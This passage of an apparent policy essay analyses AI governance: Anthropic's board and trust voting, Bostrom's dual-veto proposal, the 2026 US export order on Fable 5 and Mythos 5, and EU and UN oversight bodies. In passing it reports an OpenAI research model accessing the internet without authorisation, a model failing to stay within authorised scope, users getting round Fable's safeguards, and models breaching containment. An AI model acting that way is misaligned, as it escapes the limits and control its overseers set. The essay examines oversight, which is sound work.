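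Anthropic's board had six members from Kreps's resignation in May 2026 until at least early October. Three were appointed by the trust. The others were Amodei, who ran the company with his sister Daniela, its president, and Yasmin Razavi, who held the seat belonging to investors with preferred stock. The trust was meant to choose a majority of the board, but it went without one for months because it had not made an appointment. Nothing public suggests that the six ever split evenly, or that anyone kept the seat empty on purpose.

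After the listing, a similar vacancy would be more useful to the founders because their 50.1% now decides all three elections outside Class T, including the one that preferred investors used to control.

The seventh seat also determines whether directors chosen by the trust could remove the chief executive on their own. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss him directly. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. If the trust could choose four such directors, they could remove Amodei even if the other three objected. If it had chosen only three and the seventh seat were empty, at least one director elected by the founders would also have to vote for removal. Under the old charter, Amodei presumably could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion fails, so he would have stayed in office anyway.

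The same arithmetic applies to a dispute over safety. thezvi reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, central to the business plan. Suppose the trust's three directors wanted to postpone such work until outsiders had tested it, but the founders' three did not. A tie would let the work continue if the board had to vote to halt it. But if the board had to approve the work's budget, a tie would stop it unless the chief executive could cast the deciding vote.

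### What the structure protects against

The founders needed special votes because they own so little of the company that they could easily have lost a vote to outside investors with ordinary shares alone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, Amodei owns only about 2%, one of the smallest stakes for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades.

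An activist investor could have exploited this by buying enough shares to replace the directors, cutting safety commitments she believed were holding down profits, and selling at a higher price. Under the present terms, she could buy every Class A share the founders do not own and still have less than 39% of the general votes, too few to win a board seat. The founders' votes can also block mergers that public holders support.

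Some protection would remain after Class F ends. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year, as The Standard reports. On a board of seven, the groups would have two, two and three members. Even if Class T had also ended, a buyer would need to win elections at two annual meetings to gain a majority. While Class T exists, no buyer could gain a majority through elections, because the trust chooses most of the directors.

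The case for insulation is better than the usual case for protecting founders. Most companies that give founders extra votes hope for bolder commercial decisions. Anthropic's directors may instead have to refuse a profitable release. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions against stockholders' short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors bought shares after reading that warning, so they would find it hard to claim that a costly delay had betrayed them.

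Special shares do not protect Anthropic from the pressure of its contracts. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with almost $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, although it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If the board delayed a major model for six months, the company would still have to pay most of these bills. Google has no seat on Anthropic's board, just as Microsoft had none on OpenAI's in 2023, but it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, Rijo reports. That may give it more influence over a release than ordinary votes would.

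### Founder control and public investors

All of these defences protect founders equally well whether they are right or wrong to resist investors. Outside stockholders are sometimes more cautious than management. At Meta, they tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and management resisted them. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same issue. If Anthropic's founders became careless, its public investors could complain but could not elect a director to object in the boardroom.

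*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares Anthropic's shares with those of the New York Times Company. The Ochs-Sulzberger family controls that company and elects most of its board, but public shareholders elect about 30%. At Anthropic, public shareholders vote on three of the seven seats but can never outvote the founders on any of them. The gap between ownership and control is especially wide in The Next Web's figures for Amodei.

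Public shareholders do have one legal remedy. Delaware lets investors with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance the required interests. At the offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. But courts usually uphold informed decisions by directors who have no personal conflict, so a suit could more easily succeed against a board that ignored safety altogether than against one that considered it but judged badly.

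The founders also have conflicts of interest. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which removes much of the temptation but not all of it. Each founder still holds shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, counting options at the full share price, and so would keep about $4 billion after the donation. Dividing control among seven people protects the company if one founder has a change of heart. It offers less protection against a mistake they all make, which is more likely because they left OpenAI together and have remained close colleagues. Adding votes reduces errors only when the voters judge independently, as the earlier example of the council of nine showed.

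### What the trustees know

The trustees are independent of the company's profits, but few of them have worked on the risks they are meant to help contain. When the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, the other members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. One of the five places was still vacant. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

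thezvi describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This criticism would be less serious if the trustees had chosen safety researchers as directors. Their known choices are Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, by inference, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has spent his career in an industry that cannot sell a medicine until a regulator approves it, which is useful experience for a body that may need to delay a product. But neither man is an expert in how AI models fail.

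The trustees cannot own shares but the directors they choose can, so those directors may have a financial interest that the trust itself lacks. Hastings has stock units worth about $780,000 at the offering price, and a charitable fund he established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, as Financial Express reports. These holdings are probably small compared with his wealth, and the fund's gains would go to charity.

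Even a director with no shares would have trouble opposing a release if the only people who understood the evidence wanted to go ahead. The Amodeis sit on the board and run the company, whose staff test its models. The trustees can ask for information and resources, so they could hire their own experts and share the findings with the directors. Otherwise, the trust could elect a majority of the board and still depend on the founders to tell it when a model was dangerous.

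## The company and its host government as the two veto holders

If a developer's board decides to release a dangerous model, its home government may still stop the release. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) builds its proposal around both the company and the government. Companies would develop AGI, investors anywhere in the world could buy their shares, and the host government would set and enforce the safety rules. The companies would also strengthen their boards, and the government would promise not to seize the companies or tax them punitively.

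Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. He mainly wants an explicit version to compare with a national project or a new international body. Because the United States is already fairly close to the model, events there in 2026 give some idea of how it would work.

### Two chances to refuse

Under open global investment, a company can decline to build or release a model it considers too risky. The host government can also block a release, or shut down development until the company meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks this "dual veto" makes an extreme concentration of power less likely than it would be under a government-run project.

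Two judges do catch more than one. Suppose the company and the government each approve 30% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones, like the members of the earlier council of nine. If they judge independently and both must agree, the share of dangerous models that gets through is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 9\%,$$

and the share of safe models is 64%. If the government merely repeats what the company tells it, the second approval adds nothing.

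Bostrom's answer to slow regulation could reduce this independence. He thinks AI may advance too fast for ordinary rule-making, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials placed inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. Officials who work inside a company learn about problems sooner, but they may come to share its view of the risks. A government that owns shares in the company, or relies on its models for defence, has its own reasons to approve those models.

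Neither veto reliably stops a company or state that seeks domination. A company could use a powerful model internally without releasing it, and the government cannot forbid something it hasn't noticed. A state could pressure a company that refused to help. Bostrom lists several tools the US government already has for this, including its buying power and the Defense Production Act, which lets it make companies accept and prioritise its orders. If the company and the state shared the ambition, neither would refuse. The dual veto helps when only one of them seeks domination and the other is strong enough to resist.

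### What foreign shareholders would get

Bostrom wants foreigners, including the governments and citizens of rival states, to buy shares, with total holdings from any one country limited to perhaps 20%. They would then profit from American AI and might feel less need to race against or sabotage it.

A cap on shares says little about control, because he also suggests several classes of share. In his illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. If a company issued only Classes A and C, and Class C made up a fraction $c$ of all shares, its holders would have a majority of the votes whenever

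$$1000c > 1 - c,$$

which means just under 0.1% of the shares. Founders might hold Class C, and citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI might be allowed to buy it. A foreign state with 20% of the shares, all in Class A, would have plenty of profit and almost no say.

This also weakens Bostrom's argument that his model is fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and by nobody else would score about 0.96 worldwide, while global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But the figure for share ownership measures wealth, and founder shares with 1,000 votes each would make control much more unequal than ownership.

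To discourage the host from seizing the company, Bostrom suggests treaties, public pledges, and keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, though copies abroad also give thieves more places to steal the weights from. His most unusual suggestion is remote kill switches. Each of $M$ countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would run only while at least $N$ of these messages kept arriving.

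Suppose nine countries hold keys, and stopping the data centres should take at least six of them. Then $N$, the number of messages needed to keep the data centres running, must be 4, because six refusals leave three messages and five refusals leave four. The countries must keep renewing their permission for the data centres to run. Bostrom intends this mechanism to protect investors' contractual rights, but six governments could also use it to halt a dangerous project or to demand a larger share of the profits.

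Wide ownership could also make the government's safety veto harder to use. Bostrom expects influential shareholders to oppose confiscation because it would cost them money. A long safety shutdown would also cost them money, so they would have a strong incentive to call it confiscation.

### When companies stop themselves

A company's veto covers only its own models. Bostrom notes that a developer is less able to pause when rivals are close behind. In one version of his proposal, only one company is licensed, so it could wait longer. But the government would have to suppress that company's competitors, and would then depend heavily on it.

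Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to promise a pause in development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Under its explicit terms, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it did not need the trust's consent. In February 2026, directors chosen by the trust did not yet form a majority of the board. The trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's purpose, therefore had no veto over changes to the company's best-known safety promise.

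There is a reasonable case for the change, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But suppose three companies are equally advanced and all adopt this rule. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all three believe the next step is dangerous. The exemption therefore applies in a close race, where a pause would be most valuable and hardest for one company to make alone.

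OpenAI did stop in 2026, after failures of its own. It paused for two weeks in August after the attack on Hugging Face, and for 11 days after the research model accessed the internet without authorisation in September. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

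OpenAI made all three decisions itself, citing reasons to do with its own models, and did not wait for a rival to stop first. This is evidence against the view that competition rules out restraint, but it is limited. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it gave up the newer version. None of these decisions shows whether OpenAI would keep a pause in place while a rival overtook it.

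The way OpenAI ended its September pause would also make a joint pause difficult. OpenAI disclosed the restart three weeks late, so a competitor that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have unknowingly stayed paused three weeks too long. Companies that want to make their pauses conditional on one another need a way to check who is still pausing.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

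The US government used its veto in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was a public version of Mythos 5, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had extra safeguards to keep the public from using that ability. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned the White House that users could get around the safeguards (NDTV, *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and officials had asked for its feedback.

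The White House spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that Amodei joined three calls with senior officials and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company disabled both models for everyone, which it called the only way to be sure of complying.

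The two sides disagree about how serious the fault was. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Amodei had dismissed the warning and refused to fix the problem, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the matter also told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Another official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official quoted by NDTV called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

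Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without it. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. A company spokesperson said officials had allowed only 90 minutes to take the models down.

Outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, was apparently the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her view that the report should never have led to export controls, because the researchers had asked the models to repair faulty code and then done several steps by hand. But Fable did provide an exploit, a means of attacking a flaw, in one case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable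 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

The order was partly a safety check. Officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and Anthropic then built a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also says government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. But restricting access by nationality is a poor way to contain a dangerous model, because American attackers can still use it. The order stopped them only because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including people who were using them to protect software.

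The order also gave the government leverage over Anthropic. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity and to work with it on standards for future models. The department reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. These terms go well beyond fixing the fault that Amazon reported.

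OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, at the White House's request. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Because a competitor faced similar treatment, the order against Anthropic was probably more than a punishment. Sacks also denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Even so, the government had gained an informal power to approve releases, which no new law defined. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, note that lawyers questioned whether export controls could regulate access to a model at all.

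Almost everyone in this dispute accepted that the government should have some veto. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. thezvi thinks the White House deserves some deference when it claims an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down. An emergency order that lapsed after a few days unless the government showed its evidence to a judge would give both much of what they want.

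The June order also exposed two gaps in Bostrom's proposal. First, foreign shareholders would have kept their shares but lost the use of the product, a risk Bostrom acknowledges when he says that a host may restrict sales abroad. Second, a cap on voting shares does not limit an investor's influence with the White House. Amazon has almost no votes at Anthropic, yet it started the process that took the company's best model off the market.

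### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After contract talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that could limit federal agencies' use of its products. The company sued in response.

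The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and that the armed forces cannot rely on software if its maker might restrict its use. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the designation was retaliation for saying so in public.

On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had illegally punished it for its speech. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different law, while it considered the company's challenge. Both rulings were preliminary, and the litigation was ongoing when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls at the end of June.

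The designation looks much more like leverage than a safety check. It did not stop Anthropic from training or releasing anything, but it made refusal expensive. If the Pentagon merely distrusted the company's terms, it could have bought from someone else. The Pentagon's best reply is that other contractors might build Anthropic's models into military systems without telling it, but that would justify a rule about those systems rather than a broad label for the company.

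The case is more troubling for the dual veto than the June order. A company's refusal is supposed to restrain the state, but a state that can frighten away the company's other customers may not need the company's consent for long. A court protected Anthropic in March, but courts are not one of Bostrom's two veto holders, and they help only companies that are willing to sue. In June, Anthropic complied with the export order, although thezvi thought it would plausibly have won a legal challenge if it had been in a position to bring one.

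### An accord without a veto

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also did not settle who may stop a model or on what evidence.

Under the accord, therefore, neither an auditor who finds a serious fault nor the official Trump promised to appoint as the accord's overseer can delay a release. A board committee could, if its company gave it that authority, as OpenAI has. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise to Trump, who has other ways to punish it, such as the export controls he used in June. That may be a strong incentive to comply, but it depends on what Trump wants, and he might care more about a company's loyalty than about the auditor's findings.

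### A project run by the state

A national project would put the developer and its regulator under the same president. With no domestic competitors, it could pause longer than a company can, at least until a foreign rival caught up. It could also impose one standard of testing and security on all of the country's most advanced work. Both are real advantages for someone who mainly fears an accident or theft.

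The state itself would face fewer checks. Bostrom points to the Manhattan Project, which only a handful of congressional leaders knew about. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt's death. A legislature cannot withhold funding from a project it doesn't know about. Foreigners, about 96% of the world's population, would have no formal say.

Most safety features such a project might adopt would restrain its staff and models. Tests before each training run, strict control of the weights and two-person approval all help against spies, careless engineers and misbehaving models, but none of them restrains the person at the top. American nuclear forces work the same way. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

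A project would check the president only if it needed the consent of someone he cannot dismiss, such as a judge or a congressional committee that had to approve each major stage. Those people would also need full access to the project's test results, which would be hard to get under secrecy rules. Congress would do best to write these requirements into the law that creates the project. Once the project was running under the president's sole control, he could veto any bill to share that control, and Congress would need a supermajority to override him.

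## Separate bodies for advice, proposals and votes in the EU and the UN

A US president who ran a national AI project could veto any bill to share control of it. No European Union official has comparable power, because the EU divides lawmaking among three institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost every bill. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers represent the 27 member states, must then agree on the same text.

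The Commission has less proposal power than the school superintendent Romer and Rosenthal studied, because Parliament and the Council can amend its drafts. But they normally cannot vote on a law unless the Commission has proposed one. The Council also needs unanimity to amend a draft against the Commission's wishes, except in the last stage of negotiations.

### How the Council votes

The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation by a double majority, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. At least 55% of member states, or 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and together they must have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. It takes at least four states to block a proposal on population alone.

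Suppose Germany, France and Italy oppose a proposal to tighten the rules on AI models, and the other 24 states support it. The supporters have about 53% of the EU's population, short of the 65% threshold, but the proposal passes because blocking it takes at least four states. If Malta, with about 0.1% of the population, abstains, its abstention counts as opposition and the proposal fails.

Thirteen states of any size can also block a proposal, because that leaves only 14 in favour. The 13 smallest contain roughly a tenth of the EU's people. The double majority therefore protects small and large states from each other, but it gives opponents two ways to cause a deadlock. When a proposal doesn't come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72%, or 20 of 27, so eight states can block it instead of 13.

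The method of counting votes also affects which alliances have power. Until November 2014, each state had a fixed number of votes. Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia together had 58 of the 92 votes needed to block a proposal, or 63%. Under the new rule, which counts population, they had 64 million of the 179 million people needed, or 36%, according to Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*.

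### Who can stop a model

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, a broad category that includes frontier models (Orrick, 2024). Three other bodies advise the Commission.

| Body | Members | Power over a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Commission officials | Can demand information, test the model and have it restricted or withdrawn |
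| AI Board | One representative per member state | Gives advice; the AI Office must consult it before testing a model |
| Scientific panel | 60 independent experts | Can alert the AI Office to a risk and ask it to demand information |
| Advisory Forum | Industry, civil society and academia | Gives advice |

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than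 a fine.

This is a halting rule, so delay or doubt inside the AI Office favours the developer. The unit that supervises the most advanced models had 37 officials when its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Croatian outlet tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Commission's order would apply only to the EU market, so it could not stop an American company from training the model or selling it elsewhere.

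Member states have no veto over any of this. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult their board before it evaluates a model but does not need the board's consent. A government that wanted to shield a national company would have to persuade the Commission, whereas a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. But if the Commission were timid or captured, the board could not order it to act.

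The board also depends on the AI Office, which it advises. The office has no vote at the board's meetings, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. Ireland chaired the November meeting because it held the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months. A chair who serves longer may find it easier to press for items the AI Office would rather leave out.

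### What an expert alert can do

The scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members, currently 31 of 60. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no, unless the panel adopts a procedure that treats silence as agreement.

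The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, test the model, request changes or close the alert without acting. If it asks the experts for more evidence, the two weeks begin only when that evidence arrives. A majority of 31 of the 60 experts can therefore make the AI Office consider a danger, but the experts cannot take a model off the market even if they all agree.

A request for a developer's documents needs the support of only a third of the panel, or 20 members. The lower threshold makes sense because an unnecessary request does less harm than a false alarm. But only a rapporteur, an expert the Commission's staff have appointed to lead a task, can submit the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. Experts may start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but they would need a rapporteur's help to get the documents that might prove their case.

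The AI Office can open an inquiry without an alert. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

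Alerts would have been most useful in the 12 months before the Commission gained full powers in August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on them during that period, which began when the rules for general-purpose models started to apply. But the Commission did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), so nobody could have issued an alert for the first ten of those 12 months.

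### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. New duties for the makers and users of these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a wider package, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. If Parliament and the Council had not agreed on a text in time, the duties would have applied as planned.

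The EU AI Act Newsletter reported a breakdown in the negotiations on the AI Digital Omnibus, but the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The law was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, "at the very last minute" in the words of Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

The duties for AI used in hiring, credit and similar areas now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers on 2 August 2026 as planned. Frontier developers therefore benefited from the delays mainly where they also supply high-risk systems.

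The default seemed to favour anyone who wanted to keep the original date, because a delay needed a majority in Parliament and a double majority in the Council, and opponents could stop it in either. But many supporters of the AI Act also had reason to dislike the default. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the duties. This gave the Commission the kind of leverage Romer and Rosenthal described, and its package did more than postpone the duties.

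The package gave the Commission more authority by expanding the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office now oversees AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. There are good arguments for one specialised supervisor instead of 27 national ones, but such a change is easier to get approved when rejecting the whole package would bring unready rules into force within weeks.

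Parliament and the Council changed the draft in at least one important way. The Commission had wanted the duties to start earlier if standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law fixes those dates. This gave companies the longest delay the draft allowed, but took the choice of date away from the Commission. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply anyway unless all three institutions agree on another postponement.

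Companies that sell high-risk systems gained the most, and some of their gain may be permanent. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover a system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale during the extra 16 months could therefore escape the duties as long as its design stays much the same. The job applicants it assesses would lose protections they would have had under the original timetable.

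Critics blame industry for the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed its own delay four months later. Campaigners such as Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the wider package to lobbying by large technology companies. The sequence of events is consistent with that claim but does not prove it.

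Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the official reasons as late standards, missing authorities and a wish to reduce the burden of regulation. The delays were real, and companies could hardly follow standards that did not exist. But industry had some influence over the standards through its many seats on the committee that writes them. Nothing shows that those members worked slowly on purpose, but a drafter whose employer gains from delay has little reason to hurry, and the Commission's reasons do not address that concern.

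### Who may sit on the scientific panels

The UN also separates proposals from votes when it appoints its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people applied, according to CADE's *UN chief submits list of experts for new global AI scientific panel*. The Secretary-General submitted 40 names for the 40 seats, so the Assembly had no other candidates to choose from, which gave him considerable proposal power.

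The UN General Assembly created the AI panel without a vote in August 2025. When it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote, according to LatestLY's *UN chief says newly appointed AI panel to provide insights*. A recorded vote shows each government's position, but no state has a veto in the Assembly, which appointed all 40 members.

The membership rules differ from those of the EU's panel in several ways.

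| Rule | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 | At most 60 |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Nationality | At most two members each | One to three from each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply; at least four fifths from these countries |
| Shared affiliation | At most two members | No limit |
| Working for an AI developer | No express ban, but members must disclose conflicts | Banned during the term |
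| Other exclusions | UN employees | None by employer |
| Who appoints | General Assembly | European Commission |

The nationality limits stop any one country from dominating. Each country can hold at most 5% of the seats, which is two of 40 on the UN panel and three of 60 on the EU panel. A majority on either panel would therefore need people from at least 11 countries, provided the EU panel keeps applying its limit to outsiders too. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, 11 of its 60 experts come from outside the EU, Iceland and Norway, including two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and one Chinese researcher. Rules that favour Europeans suit a body that serves EU law, but most of the largest frontier developers are American or Chinese.

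Nationality is only a rough guide to how someone will judge a model. An early draft of the UN resolution (United Nations, 2025) limited only how many members could share a nationality, so five employees of one company could have served together if they came from five countries. The final text prevented this by adding the limit on affiliation. It does not limit how many members may depend on the same funder, so members from ten universities could all rely on grants from one foundation.

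Shared influences matter because they make people's mistakes resemble one another. Suppose each of $n$ experts estimates a risk, their estimates are equally reliable, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average from

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent experts. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a fairly weak correlation, 40 experts are worth about eight independent ones and 60 are worth about nine. No number of extra members could raise this above ten. A seat-diversity rule helps only if it lowers $\rho$, and a nationality limit won't do much if errors come mainly from shared training, funding or sources of information.

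The EU's ban on working for developers addresses a more direct conflict, but it applies to an expert's own job and contracts and does not expressly cover an employer's contracts. Two members of different nationalities, Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix, have worked at Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this work biased either of them. People who have tested frontier models are among those best able to recognise a dangerous one, so banning them all would deprive the panel of much of its expertise. Each expert must instead publish a declaration of interests, which lets outsiders look for conflicts but doesn't remove them.

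The regulation also sets no waiting period before an expert may join a developer, so the hope of a later job could influence experts just as it could influence regulators.

The experts have less protection from the Commission than from the companies. The Commission appoints them, can renew their terms and can dismiss those who no longer meet its conditions. It pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts that experts prepare on their own initiative, so an expert who thinks the AI Office is ignoring a danger may have to work unpaid to report it. On the UN panel, the risk to independence comes from donors, because the General Assembly encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions to the panel, which they must disclose.

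### What a panel can do without a veto

In October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting about AI systems escaping their developers' control. Its experts then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the breach affected the EU, and list the changes they had made since. The AI Office can fine a developer that gives false or incomplete answers, which an outside expert asking the same questions in an open letter could not do.

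Better questions do not guarantee that anyone will act on the answers. Uuk describes an open letter in which several policy groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the requests with tests, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. The signatories also warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The panel can help with this if the Commission chooses to appoint panel members to test models, as the law allows.

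The UN panel has fewer powers. It can assess existing research but cannot require a company to hand over unpublished test results. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the panel's preliminary report, released in Geneva in July 2026, emphasised the urgent need for guardrails and presented evidence of harm to children, women and democratic institutions. Their organisation had campaigned for such a panel, so their account is a sympathetic one.

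Having no binding power also gives the UN's AI panel some freedom. Governments must approve the main summaries of the UN's climate science panel line by line, which lets a determined state weaken a sentence it dislikes. The AI panel's founding resolution includes no such step, so the panel's members can publish an unwelcome finding without any government's consent. They also cannot block a developer's releases, so developers have less to gain from influencing them than from influencing a regulator.

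Governments can still limit the panel in other ways. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027. The resolution already limits that mandate to non-military AI, so the panel would not be allowed to assess a dangerous model that a state trained for its armed forces.

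## The great-power veto from atomic energy to superintelligence

Unlike the UN's scientific panel, the Security Council can impose sanctions on states or authorise force against them. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions. In 1946 the United States proposed suspending that veto for atomic energy alone.

### The Baruch Plan

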